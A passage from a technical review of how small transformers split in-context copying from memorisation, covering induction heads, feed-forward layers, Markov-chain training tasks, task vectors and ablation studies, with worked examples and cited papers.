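| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | mostly the generic token | almost always the target |
| ReLU | linear | more of the target, lowest loss | more of the target |
| linear | ReLU | more of the generic token | more of the target |

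When the second feed-forward layer was linear, removing the first worked better, so much of the preference for the generic token had apparently moved to the first. The top row is more surprising, because the model mostly stopped copying without the first feed-forward layer, which sits between the two attention layers. That layer may have helped prepare the keys for the induction head, or the second attention layer may merely have adapted to its output and failed without it. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations. In the middle row, copying survived the same removal, so two-layer models do not always need this layer to copy.

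Without feed-forward layers, attention must also store the generic token. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in the first layer's output matrix. Keeping only 5 per cent of the matrix's rank slightly improved the prediction of the target, but keeping 1 per cent ruined it. For a single matrix trained on two possible targets plus a generic token, they also proved that the full matrix learns the correct mixture, while its best rank-one approximation eventually predicts the target alone. The strongest direction in the matrix distinguishes the two targets, and a weaker one raises the generic token for both. Attention weights can therefore hold a memorised response alongside the copying mechanism, in a part that can be removed.

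### Pair statistics in language models

Chen and colleagues applied a similar cut to Pythia-1B, an open language model with 16 layers. They replaced one feed-forward weight matrix in the last layer with an approximation that kept about 1 per cent of its rank. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. A cut in layer 11 had a similar effect on sentences whose answer is a name from the context, such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". At one point in training, this cut raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

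The name is a copied answer, but "Spain" is not in the prompt, so the model must have memorised it. The Madrid result therefore separates a generic answer from a specific one, and gives little evidence about whether memory and copying happen in different layers. Chen and colleagues also chose the layer and rank for each task by searching for the best result, which makes the effect look more general than it may be. Results on a benchmark of school mathematics problems were mixed. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent with one worked example in the prompt, but fell slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent, with eight.

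Another way to locate the pairs is to search for the smallest set of weights that can predict them when all other weights are set to zero, as Chang and Bergen (2025) did in *Bigram Subnetworks*. In Pythia 1B, using only 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings gave losses that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a true pair model. Zeroing these weights in the full model made it repeat a single common token, but zeroing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

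Feed-forward layers held 82.1 per cent of the selected weights, a modest excess over the roughly two thirds of all weights they hold in a standard transformer. The first feed-forward layer held more of the selected weights than any other part of the network, which is more informative. But the search found the same concentration in an untrained model, although its pair predictions were worse, so the search method may partly determine the location.

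### Training one part at a time

Removing a layer from a trained model can break other layers that depend on it. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* by freezing one part of the model at its random starting values, so the rest could adapt during training. One variant had frozen feed-forward layers, and another had frozen query and key matrices, though its attention could still vary with the text. In a third, MixiT, every position mixed in the others with fixed random weights that didn't depend on the tokens.

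The retrieval task presents up to 30 random key–value pairs and then repeats one of the keys, so the model has to copy that key's value. The memorisation task has 262,144 keys, each with a fixed random value from 1 to 512.

| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Memorisation accuracy | Bits memorised per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Random feed-forward layers | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
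| Random queries and keys | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| Fixed random mixing (MixiT) | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

This is the clearest evidence for the division of labour. Random feed-forward layers badly reduced memory but did not harm copying, while fixed mixing did the reverse. The model with fixed mixing scored 11 per cent on retrieval, no better than picking one of the values in the sequence at random, which would be right about 13 per cent of the time. The model with random feed-forward layers had half as many trained parameters as the full model, which explains part of its poor memory, but it also stored less per parameter.

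The perfect retrieval score shows that copying does not need *trained* feed-forward layers. But a random ReLU layer is still nonlinear, and the trained attention layers could have used its output. Testing an attention-only model would show whether copying needs feed-forward layers at all.

Fixed mixing works for recall because the lookup can take place at a single position. Suppose every ordered pair of tokens has its own arbitrary answer, as a first name and surname together identify a person. Attention only has to bring the first token $a$ to the position of the second token $b$, which gives the vector

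$$x = E(b) + R\,E(a)$$

where $R$ marks $a$ as the earlier token. A linear readout cannot single out arbitrary pairs, just as added scores could not single out "hot dog", but a ReLU unit can. If the vectors are orthogonal and of length one,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(b)\cdot x + R\,E(a)\cdot x - 1\big)$$

equals 1 when both tokens are present in the right order and 0 when either is missing. Its output weights can then raise the logit of the stored answer. Attention here does not compare anything or choose where to look, as it must in an induction head, and a fixed pattern is enough.

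Dong and colleagues' fully trained model had about 790,000 parameters, or three for each association it memorised. That is too few to give every association its own hidden unit, because a single unit has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream. The network must therefore share its units among many associations, with each answer depending on a combination of active units.

Still, training attention's query and key matrices as well raised memorisation accuracy from 69 to 100 per cent, while adding only 66,000 parameters. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) argues that memorisation benefits when attention produces linearly separable representations, which may explain the gain. Attention would then make the inputs easier to tell apart, and the feed-forward layer would store the answers.

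### Memories in the attention weights

Attention weights can also store information, as Bietti and colleagues' original task shows. In their model with fixed triggers, the induction head was active only after the characters that had been triggers in training. With random triggers, it was active after every repeated character. The attention weights had therefore memorised which characters call for copying. In the hand-built version, these characters are the tokens included in the sum for $W_K^{(2)}$. The sum does not include their successors, which change with every sequence. Chen and colleagues' second head had similarly memorised which token to avoid.

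Attention can also store the answers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer can answer every question in an artificial fact-recall task if either part has enough parameters. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. The attention layer's value matrices can store the facts instead of the feed-forward layer.

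*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) uses a special accuracy measure to check whether a transformer retrieves facts from its feed-forward layer or has memorised them in its attention weights. The score exceeded 99 per cent after four changes to the architecture. One fixed attention's value and output matrices to the identity, so they could not store anything, and another removed the residual connections. A transformer can therefore store facts entirely in a feed-forward layer, but only if its design rules out some of the other places to store them.

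Evidence from larger models is mixed. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) removes the feed-forward layers and reports that the lost capability is storing knowledge in the weights, although it acknowledges that attention weights store associations too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families and finds that Qwen-based models are an exception, because their early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recalling a fact at the last token of its subject. The way a model family is built or trained may therefore determine where its models store facts.

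The same disagreement appears in studies of prompts that contradict a model's knowledge. In models that handle both images and text, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) finds that attention favours what the image shows, while feed-forward layers reinforce what the model learned in training, which matches the small models well. Other researchers had looked for a split within attention between "context heads" and "memory heads", but the evidence for that split is weaker. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) finds that the two kinds of knowledge are superposed, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Turning off a single head may therefore not reliably push a model towards either the context or its memory.

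## Models trained on many Markov chains: two different circuits

In Bietti and colleagues' task, the memorised pairs were the same in every sequence. Memory and context depend on each other more closely when the training data contain many tables of pair probabilities and each sequence follows one of them. A model can memorise the tables and use the sequence to identify which one applies, or it can estimate the probabilities without stored tables by counting pairs in the sequence. Small transformers learn both methods, using a different circuit for each, and the number of tables largely determines which one they end up with.

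### A new chain for every sequence

In the simplest case, every sequence comes from a new Markov chain, so the model has no fixed set of tables to memorise. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models on such sequences, using chains with two or three states, and measured throughout training how far the models' predictions were from three reference strategies. The predictions were uniform at first, then quickly moved close to the frequencies of single states and stayed there for a long time. A second sudden improvement brought them close to the in-context count estimate, and by then the attention maps matched the hand-built two-head circuit. One-layer models never made the second improvement.

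Edelman and colleagues tested whether the long plateau helps or hinders learning the full solution by changing the training chains so that the state frequencies contained no useful information. The models then learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains, so the simpler solution seems to delay the better one. Models with three heads per layer went through similar stages on order-2 chains, predicting first from single states, then from one-token matches, and finally from two-token matches.

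These models have no feed-forward layers, so training can produce the whole counting circuit from attention alone. The readout needs a logarithm, but Edelman and colleagues report that a straight-line approximation of it comes close to the best possible loss in practice, at least for chains this small.

### Four strategies for a fixed set of chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains fixed before training. The set contained between 4 and 2,048 chains over ten states, and each sequence came from one of them. They found that a weighted mixture of four strategies reproduced the transformers' predictions almost perfectly.

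Gibson and colleagues used the same task to find the circuits behind the strategies. Their main model has two layers, each with one attention head and a feed-forward layer, and a residual stream of width 64. They trained it on sequences of 256 states from $K$ fixed chains.

Two of the four strategies use only the current sequence. State counting gives each state a probability based on how often it has occurred, whatever the current state is. Pair counting is the in-context count estimate, with one added to each count. The other two strategies, state recall and pair recall, use the memorised tables $T_1, \dots, T_K$. If the current state is $a$, they predict

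$$P(b \mid a) = \sum_{m=1}^{K} w_m\, T_m(b \mid a)$$

where $w_m$ is the probability, given the sequence so far, that chain $m$ produced it. State recall calculates this probability from single states and pair recall from transitions:

$$w_m^{\text{state}} \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_m(t_i), \qquad w_m^{\text{pair}} \propto p_m(t_1) \prod_{i=2}^{n} T_m(t_i \mid t_{i-1})$$

Here $p_m(t)$ is the long-run frequency of state $t$ in chain $m$.

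As an example, suppose the training set has just two chains over A and B. One switches to the other state with probability 0.9 at every step, and the other stays where it is with probability 0.9. After A B A B, the four strategies give these probabilities for A:

| Strategy | Label in Gibson and colleagues | Calculation | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| State counting | 1-Gen | (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) | 0.50 |
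| Pair counting | 2-Gen | (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) | 0.67 |
| State recall | 1-Mem | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Pair recall | 2-Mem | odds of 729 to 1 for the switching chain | 0.90 |

State recall cannot use the sequence to distinguish the two chains, because both visit A and B equally often. Pair recall assigns almost all the probability to the right chain after only three transitions. But if the sequence came from a new chain in which A and B were always equally likely to come next, pair recall's prediction would usually settle near 0.9 or 0.1, while pair counting's would approach the correct value of 0.5.

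Recall has a large advantage on familiar chains. With 128 chains over ten states, Gibson and colleagues calculate that ideal pair recall nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states. State recall needs about 1,000, and pair counting becomes comparable to pair recall only at about 10,000. Recall needs less context because picking one chain out of 128 takes only seven bits of information, while counting has to estimate a hundred probabilities.

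### Telling the strategies apart

Park and colleagues tested the models' behaviour in two ways. To detect whether a model uses pairs of consecutive states, they shuffled the input, which breaks up the pairs but leaves the state frequencies unchanged. Only a model that uses pairs should then change its predictions much. To detect memorised tables, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain and worked out the transition table its predictions implied. If the model relies on memory, that table is closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables.

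Gibson and colleagues compared the model's predictions with all four ideal strategies, on both familiar and new chains. They also measured how much weight the first attention layer gives to the previous state, and how much the second gives to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. For each layer they calculated an effective number of attended positions, the exponential of the attention's entropy. This is 256 if the weight is spread equally over 256 positions, and 1 if it all goes to one position. The strategies have distinct attention patterns:

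| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| State counting | spread over the sequence | little used |
| State recall | spread over the sequence | little used |
| Pair counting | on the previous state | on the states that followed earlier matches |
| Pair recall | on the previous state | spread over the sequence |

State counting and state recall differ in their feed-forward layers, not in their attention. In state counting, the first feed-forward layer turns the averaged states directly into logits, and the current state has almost no effect. In state recall, both feed-forward layers use the averaged states and the current state to retrieve a memorised row of probabilities.

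All the models begin with state counting. When $K$ is small, they move on to state recall and then gradually to pair recall. When $K$ is large, they jump to pair counting. For values in between, they jump to pair counting and later shift gradually to pair recall, so their predictions for new chains first improve and then get worse.

### Tracing the connections

Attention patterns show which positions a head attends to, but not which layer supplies its queries and keys or which layers use its output. Gibson and colleagues therefore represented the model as a graph with 23 connections, treating the queries, keys and values of each attention layer separately. Using 512 sequences, they ablated one connection at a time by replacing its vectors with their average.

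The connections with large effects formed a draft circuit. To test it, they cut all the other connections at once, then added or removed single connections, which led to small corrections. In the pair-counting circuit, for instance, they removed a connection between the two feed-forward layers and added one from the second attention layer to the readout. The pair-counting circuit comes from a model trained on 1,024 chains, and the pair-recall circuit from one trained on 32.

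| Component | Pair counting | Pair recall |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | fetches the previous state | fetches the previous state |
| First feed-forward layer | re-encodes the current and previous states | gives each pair of states a nonlinear code |
| Second attention layer | finds matches and averages what followed | averages the codes of all pairs |
| Second feed-forward layer | turns the average into logits | combines the average with the current state and retrieves a memorised row |

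The pair-counting circuit is an induction circuit with an extra step through the first feed-forward layer. In the textbook version, the induction head takes its query and value from the original embeddings and its key from the previous-token head. In the trained model, all three come mainly from the first feed-forward layer. Gibson and colleagues suggest that this layer may remove noise or translate the pair into a more convenient form. The algorithm doesn't require the layer, as Edelman's attention-only models show. Models that Gibson and colleagues trained with nothing between the two attention layers also formed an induction circuit. The ablation therefore shows that the second attention layer had learned to read the feed-forward layer's output, but not that matching would have been harder without that layer.

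The second feed-forward layer has a clearer role in pair counting, since it can turn the averages from the second attention layer into the logarithms that the readout needs.

### Why the code for a pair must be nonlinear

In pair recall, the second attention layer spreads its weight over the whole sequence. Everything that the model knows about the order of the states therefore has to survive an average. Write the code for state $a$ followed by state $b$ as $\lambda(a,b)$. Averaging the codes over a sequence of $n$ states gives the task vector

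$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \lambda(t_{i-1}, t_i)$$

Attention alone would encode each pair of states linearly, as $\lambda(a,b) = U a + W b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the states' embeddings and $U$ and $W$ are matrices. The average of these codes would then depend only on how often each state comes first in a pair and how often it comes second, and both frequencies are nearly the same as the state's overall frequency.

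Take the sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB. Each has four As and four Bs, and each contains seven pairs. In both, A comes first in four pairs and B in three, while A comes second in three pairs and B in four. With a linear code, both sequences therefore have the same task vector:

$$\varphi = \frac{4UA + 3UB + 3WA + 4WB}{7}$$

Yet A is always followed by B in one sequence and half the time by A in the other. (With ABABAB, the averages differ slightly because of the ends of the sequence, and the difference vanishes as the sequences get longer.)

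A single ReLU unit can distinguish ABABABAB from AABBAABB. Suppose it outputs 1 for the pair AA and 0 for every other pair, as in the two-token lookup that joins a first name to a surname. Its average over adjacent pairs is then 0 for the first sequence and 2/7 for the second. With one such unit for each possible pair, averaging their outputs would give the frequency of every pair.

Gibson and colleagues conclude that pair recall requires the first feed-forward layer, but their argument rules out only linear codes. The model normalises the residual stream before the second attention layer, and this nonlinear step might preserve some information about pairs without any feed-forward layer. In the trained model, though, the traced connections run through the feed-forward layer.

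The second feed-forward layer has to be nonlinear for a similar reason. Its output must depend on the combination of the task vector and the current state. In the example with the switching and staying chains, evidence for the switching chain should raise B's probability after A and lower it after B. A readout that only added separate contributions from the task vector and the current state would change B's logit by the same amount in both cases.

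### Swapping task vectors

If the task vector encodes which chain generated the sequence, moving it from one sequence to another should change the chain the model uses. Gibson and colleagues took a model trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from one chain, and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the model on a sequence from another chain, replacing that layer's output with the saved vectors. The model's predictions now followed the first chain's transition probabilities from the current state of the second sequence. Swapping in the other direction had the corresponding effect.

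This is strong causal evidence that the second feed-forward layer gets the identity of the chain from the averaged vector and the current state from elsewhere. A similar swap worked in models that used state recall, where the relevant vector comes from the first attention layer. Task vectors therefore seem to be a general feature of recall in these models.

The task vector could hold either the pair frequencies or a label for the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each from the model's task vectors. For comparison, they built vectors to carry one kind of information and tested how well the other could be recovered from them. The model's vectors exceeded this benchmark for the chain's identity when the number of chains was small enough for the model's width, but never for pair frequencies. The vector therefore works more like a label, or a list of probabilities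 over labels, than a table of counts.

The tables that the label selects may be stored in the feed-forward layers. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains from neurons in these layers when a model was using recall. They could not do so while the model was using pair counting, but could again once it returned to recall. They describe this evidence as preliminary, but it is consistent with a decoder in the feed-forward layer.

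The full circuit is less certain at higher $K$. In the models trained on 64 and 128 chains, the traced connections alone did not reproduce the predictions well, and adding more connections one at a time brought only small improvements. The swap still worked in both models, so the evidence for an averaged task vector covers more models than the evidence for the exact circuit around it.

### A race determines the first threshold

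The induction circuit appeared during training only when $K$ exceeded about 94. Gibson and colleagues found this threshold by searching for the number of chains at which the second layer's attention to matches first rose above 0.45. Near the threshold, whether the circuit formed depended on chance. They trained 64 models with different random starting weights on 94 chains. Some formed the circuit fairly early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

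A limit on memory seems the obvious explanation, since a model that cannot store 94 tables would have to count instead. But models went on to memorise many more chains than that if training continued for long enough. Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the value of $K$, while learning to recognise the chains takes longer when there are more of them. If the model's output is roughly a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

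$$P \approx \theta P_{\text{count}} + (1-\theta) P_{\text{recall}}$$

then training increases $\theta$ whenever counting gives the correct next state a higher probability than recall does. A larger $\theta$ also means a larger gradient for the counting circuit and a smaller one for the recall circuit. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

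Gibson and colleagues tested this account with two interventions. In the first, they reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing what the model computes. This slowed the development of the induction circuit and roughly doubled the threshold. In the second, they gave the second feed-forward layer the chain's true identity during training. Recall then developed sooner, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

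Reducing the gradient is the less confounded test, because it changes the speed of learning without changing the model's capacity. Supplying the chain's identity also means the model no longer has to build a task vector. Even so, a pure capacity limit would not predict the first result. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already reached the same conclusion with a small transformer on a different artificial task.

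The threshold of 94 chains is specific to this setup. Park and colleagues saw a sharp change above 64 chains in a model of the same width, which is in good agreement, but a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it counted pairs. They infer that wider models learn the recall strategies sooner. Width may therefore affect the threshold by changing how quickly the model memorises.

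In Park and colleagues' experiments, pair counting did not become the dominant method when chains had only two states, even with 2,048 training chains. A two-state chain has two free probabilities, so 2,048 random chains cover the possibilities densely. For a new chain, the model would typically have memorised one whose probabilities differ by about 0.01, and recalling it would work nearly as well as counting.

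Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found the same broad division in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on between 1 and 10,000 chains over 30 states. With many chains and a wide enough residual stream, the models suddenly began to generalise and the induction pattern appeared. With many chains but a width of 32 or less, the models neither memorised nor generalised, plausibly because they lacked room to represent the current and previous states separately at each position, as a 30-state induction circuit must.

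When trained on few chains, Lepage and colleagues' models memorised them, and their attention was uniform. This resembles state recall more than pair recall, which needs attention to the previous state. Training stopped after 10,000 steps, so the models may not have had time to develop pair recall. A model trained on a single chain doesn't need to look at the context at all, but when Lepage and colleagues randomly relabelled the chain's states for every sequence, the models generalised about as well as with unlimited new chains. The relevant measure of diversity is therefore the number of different transition tables the model encounters, whether they come from new chains or from relabelling.

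### Is there a second threshold?

Of the two strategies that use pairs, recall has the lower loss on familiar chains, so a model that has learned to count can still improve by memorising. Park and colleagues use this to explain the gradual loss of generalisation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a related account, in which a hybrid that relies on both weights and context replaces learning from context. Pair recall is broadly this kind of hybrid, since the tables are stored in the weights and the model uses the context to choose one.

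Gibson and colleagues propose that this change stops happening above about 7,000 chains. They measured the time between the appearance of the induction circuit and the moment when the training loss fell below the loss of ideal pair counting, which is impossible without some memorisation. The time grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(K_2 - K)^2}, \qquad K_2 \approx 7{,}000$$

By this formula, the wait is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, apart from a linear term in their fit. They obtained a second estimate from the fraction of chains that a model memorises. This fraction begins to fall above about 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero near 5,000.

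Both figures are extrapolations, and a model that still hasn't memorised its chains may simply need more training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports this doubt with results from linear regression, where the model infers a linear rule from examples. Models trained on 256 or 512 tasks generalised throughout 100,000 steps, but their predictions were moving towards the memorising solution faster than towards the generalising one. The paper predicts the same at every level of diversity it examined, though a second threshold could still exist at a much higher number of tasks.

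*A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* shows that, as the set of chains becomes more diverse, the ideal predictor for the fixed set approaches the count estimate. Memorising the chains therefore improves predictions less, which also makes the boundary between memorising and counting hard to see. According to the paper, the limits of an architecture can then favour counting, which needs less capacity.

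To find out what limits recall, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model in which a feed-forward network encodes each pair, a plain average of the encodings gives the task vector, and another network decodes it with the current state. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains beyond which memorising no longer helped, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut that number by a factor of ten. The number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. Recognising a chain thus seems easier than retrieving its probabilities, and the main bottleneck is the last feed-forward layer.

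### Counting without an induction head

The reduced model cannot form an induction head because its average gives every pair the same weight. It still learned to predict new chains almost as well as ideal pair counting when the training chains were diverse and the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions. Ten states form 100 possible pairs, so a vector of that length can hold the frequency of every pair.

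A feed-forward layer can then do the selection that an induction head does with attention. Let $f_{ab}$ be the share of pairs in the sequence that consist of $a$ followed by $b$. If the current state is $s$, the hidden unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_{ab} + \mathbb{1}[s = a] - 1\big)$$

equals $f_{ab}$ when $s = a$ and 0 otherwise. One unit per pair is enough to pick out the row for the current state. After a further nonlinear step that takes logarithms, the softmax divides by the row's total and produces the count estimate. The induction head selects the relevant positions before it averages, whereas this method averages everything and selects afterwards.

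Gibson and colleagues confirmed that the full transformer can learn to count this way. They forced its second attention layer to weight all positions equally, which rules out an induction head, and pair counting still appeared once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions. A transformer can therefore make induction-style predictions from pairs without using attention to match tokens by content, provided it has feed-forward layers both before and after the equal-weight attention layer.

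A single vector has limits in language models too. Dong et al. (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted that task vectors would fail to represent high-rank mappings, whose outputs vary in many independent directions, and confirmed this in practical models. A task vector that stores pair counts is limited by the number of possible pairs, which grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for the vector to give each its own dimension. An induction head needs each position to record only two tokens.

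## Repeating blocks and cyclic sequences

A sequence can be cyclic in two ways. A new random block may repeat through the text, as in D K R F D K R F, so the model has to read the block from the context before it can continue it. Or the order may be the same in every text, so the weights can store it. For example, Tuesday comes after Monday, and a counter modulo $m$ goes from $x$ to $x+1$, and from $m-1$ back to 0. Copying is enough to continue a repeated block, but with a fixed order the model also has to predict tokens that have not yet appeared in the text.

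### Matching tokens or counting back

An ordinary induction head continues a repeating block correctly when every token in the block is different. The block A B A C is harder because A has two successors. After A B A C A B A, the count estimate favours B, but the next token is C if the block is repeating. At the first A of each new block, the counts for B and C are tied. Copying from the latest match does even worse because B and C alternate after A, so the latest successor is always wrong.

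Matching two tokens is enough to predict the next one here, since B always follows C A, and C always follows B A. Other blocks need more context. In A A A B, the model needs a context of three As in a row to predict B reliably. If $P$ is the shortest period of the sequence, $P-1$ tokens are always enough, because each additional token of context distinguishes at least one more position in the block until all $P$ are distinct.

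A model can also choose which token to copy by position alone. In a sequence with period $P$, the next token equals the one $P$ places before it, so a head at the current position has to look back $P-1$ places. At position 7 of A B A C A B A, it looks back three places to position 4 and copies C. One attention head with suitable position scores can do this, without a previous-token head or a feed-forward layer. The lower bound for one-layer models does not apply, because the position to copy from does not depend on the tokens. However, it does depend on the period. If all the training sequences have the same period, the weights can store it.

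### What small models learn from repeated blocks

Attention-only models with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters learned some unexpected circuits on this kind of data. Each 24-letter training sequence was a random six-letter block repeated four times. The models had four heads per layer and no layer normalisation. Some had one layer, some had one layer with the smeared keys described earlier, and some had two.

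In the one-layer model with smeared keys, two heads copied the letter five places back, which is the period minus one. The other two heads attended to the last few letters and lowered their probability. The direct path from the embedding to the readout also lowered the probability of the current letter. This helps because the next letter in a random block matches the current one only once in 26 times, and the other letters of the block are much better guesses. Ruling letters out may be worth the capacity with four heads and only six letters to choose from, but it would be less useful with a vocabulary of 50,000.

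The same behavior makes the models fail on some valid inputs. On blocks such as A A B B C C, the average loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in the one-layer model with smeared keys, and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model. Such blocks are rare in random data, so training did little to correct the error.

In the two-layer model, second-layer heads used keys that a first-layer head had shifted by some positions, much as in the induction circuit. They seemed to copy from the first occurrence of a letter, not the latest. The training data cannot distinguish these two rules, because all four blocks in a sequence are identical, but sequences that begin with two different blocks can, such as X Y Z R S T A B C D E F. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.73 when the first block then repeated and 6.42 when the second did. The one-layer model with smeared keys had losses of 0.99 and 0.73 in the same two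 cases. The two models had therefore learned very different rules, despite having similar losses on the training task.

### Why perfect accuracy does not prove an induction head

If all training blocks have the same length $P$ and no repeated tokens, an induction head and a head that looks back $P-1$ places attend to the same position and copy the same token. Their accuracy and attention maps are therefore identical, but changing the period can make their predictions differ. Suppose a model trained on blocks of six letters receives A B C D A B C D A. An induction head predicts B, while a head that looks back five places copies the D at position 4.

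Mooraj's *Mechanistic Analysis of Induction in a Tiny Transformer* describes a two-layer model with feed-forward layers that continued repeated blocks of eight tokens perfectly, even though its attention to the expected position was close to uniform. Mooraj concludes that the model used a shortcut based on position, but the evidence does not rule out an induction circuit. Mooraj appears to have measured attention eight tokens back, at the earlier copy of the *current* token, whereas an induction head attends seven tokens back, to the token after that copy. Removing the position embeddings reduced accuracy almost to chance, but this would also disable a previous-token head that relies on position.

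Repeated tokens within a block offer another test. If a block's eight tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 20, about 80 per cent of blocks contain a repeated token. A one-token induction head often could not determine the next token in such blocks, so perfect accuracy would mean that the model was also matching longer contexts or using position.

### Correcting a blurred match with more layers

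In *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Sander and Peyré (2024) prove by explicit construction that, for periodic sequences, repeating the attention layer can remove the blur that small attention scores cause in an induction head's prediction. They represent tokens as unit vectors $x_t$ and assume that each token has the same successor throughout a sequence.

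The first layer places the previous token and the current token side by side at every position. It encodes position $t$ as a single number, $p_t = (-1)^t\, n\, t$, where $n$ is a large constant. The head that fetches the previous token gives position $s$ the score $-p_s p_t$. This score is positive only if $s$ and $t$ differ by an odd number, and the positive scores grow with $s$, so $s = t-1$ scores highest. A feed-forward layer then marks the first position, which has no predecessor, and does nothing else in the construction.

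From then on, each position holds a running prediction $u_t$ of its next token. All further layers have the same weights, with two heads each, and make the update

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\left(\sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\, x_{s+1} - \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\, u_s\right), \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot x_s}}{\sum_{r\le t} e^{x_t\cdot x_r}}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The first sum is an induction head. The second sum fetches the predictions that the model currently holds at the positions of similar tokens. The difference shows how wrong these predictions are, and the update corrects for it. Sander and Peyré call the method causal kernel descent. The kernel is the similarity function $e^{x\cdot y}$, the descent is a version of gradient descent on the squared prediction error, and the method is causal because each position uses only tokens up to its own.

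After many layers, the predictions settle at

$$u_t = \sum_{s<t} e^{x_t\cdot x_s - 1}\,(x_{s+1} - u_s)$$

which adds up all earlier errors, weighted by similarity. For the sequence A B A B A B with orthogonal vectors, an error at the same token has a weight of 1 and an error at the other token has a weight of $1/e$, or about 0.37. The predictions then develop as follows:

| Position | Current token | Amount of A predicted | Amount of B predicted |
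|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | A | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 4 | B | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 5 | A | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 6 | B | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A single induction head with the same scores would level off at $e/(e+1)$, or 73 per cent, for the correct token, however long the sequence. In the table, the error on the correct token shrinks by a factor of about seven with each cycle. Sander and Peyré prove that this error shrinks exponentially for every periodic sequence that meets their assumptions.

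The construction needs many layers. If attention uses exponentials without the softmax division, the predictions are exact once there are as many layers as tokens. With softmax, the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many layers. Larger attention scores would give a sharp match in one step, so the extra layers are mainly an alternative to large weights. Training may reduce the depth needed. On sequences in which a vector rotates by a fixed amount at each step, a six-layer version with fine-tuned weights predicted better than the infinitely deep construction after about 20 tokens.

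The block A B A C violates the assumption of a single successor because A is followed by both B and C. Sander and Peyré suggest combining several consecutive tokens into one longer vector. With two tokens per vector, the four states A C, B A, A B and C A each have only one successor, and the method becomes a form of two-token matching.

### Choosing the lag from the context

If the period changes between sequences, a head that counts back must determine how far to go in each one. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a version of this problem using Markov chains in which each token depends only on the token $k$ places before it. The lag $k$ comes from a small set and changes between sequences, but the transition probabilities stay the same, so the model can memorise them.

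Their attention-only construction has three layers. At position $i$, the first layer looks back by every possible lag at once and asks how well each of those earlier tokens explains the current one. Its attention weight for lag $k$ is

$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{T(t_i \mid t_{i-k})}{\sum_{l} T(t_i \mid t_{i-l})}$$

where $T$ is the memorised table and the sum runs over the possible lags. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence. It has one head per lag, and each head reads positions at regular intervals, which keeps the evidence for different lags from mixing. The third layer gives lag $k$ the weight

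$$w_k = \frac{e^{\beta \bar p_k}}{\sum_l e^{\beta \bar p_l}}$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average for that lag. It then looks back by $k-1$ places and copies the token there, and the readout applies the table $T$.

A repeating block corresponds to a table in which every token returns unchanged after $k$ steps. The theory excludes this extreme case, but it shows how the method works. For two copies of A B A C and possible lags of 2, 3 and 4, the weights are:

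| Position | Token | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
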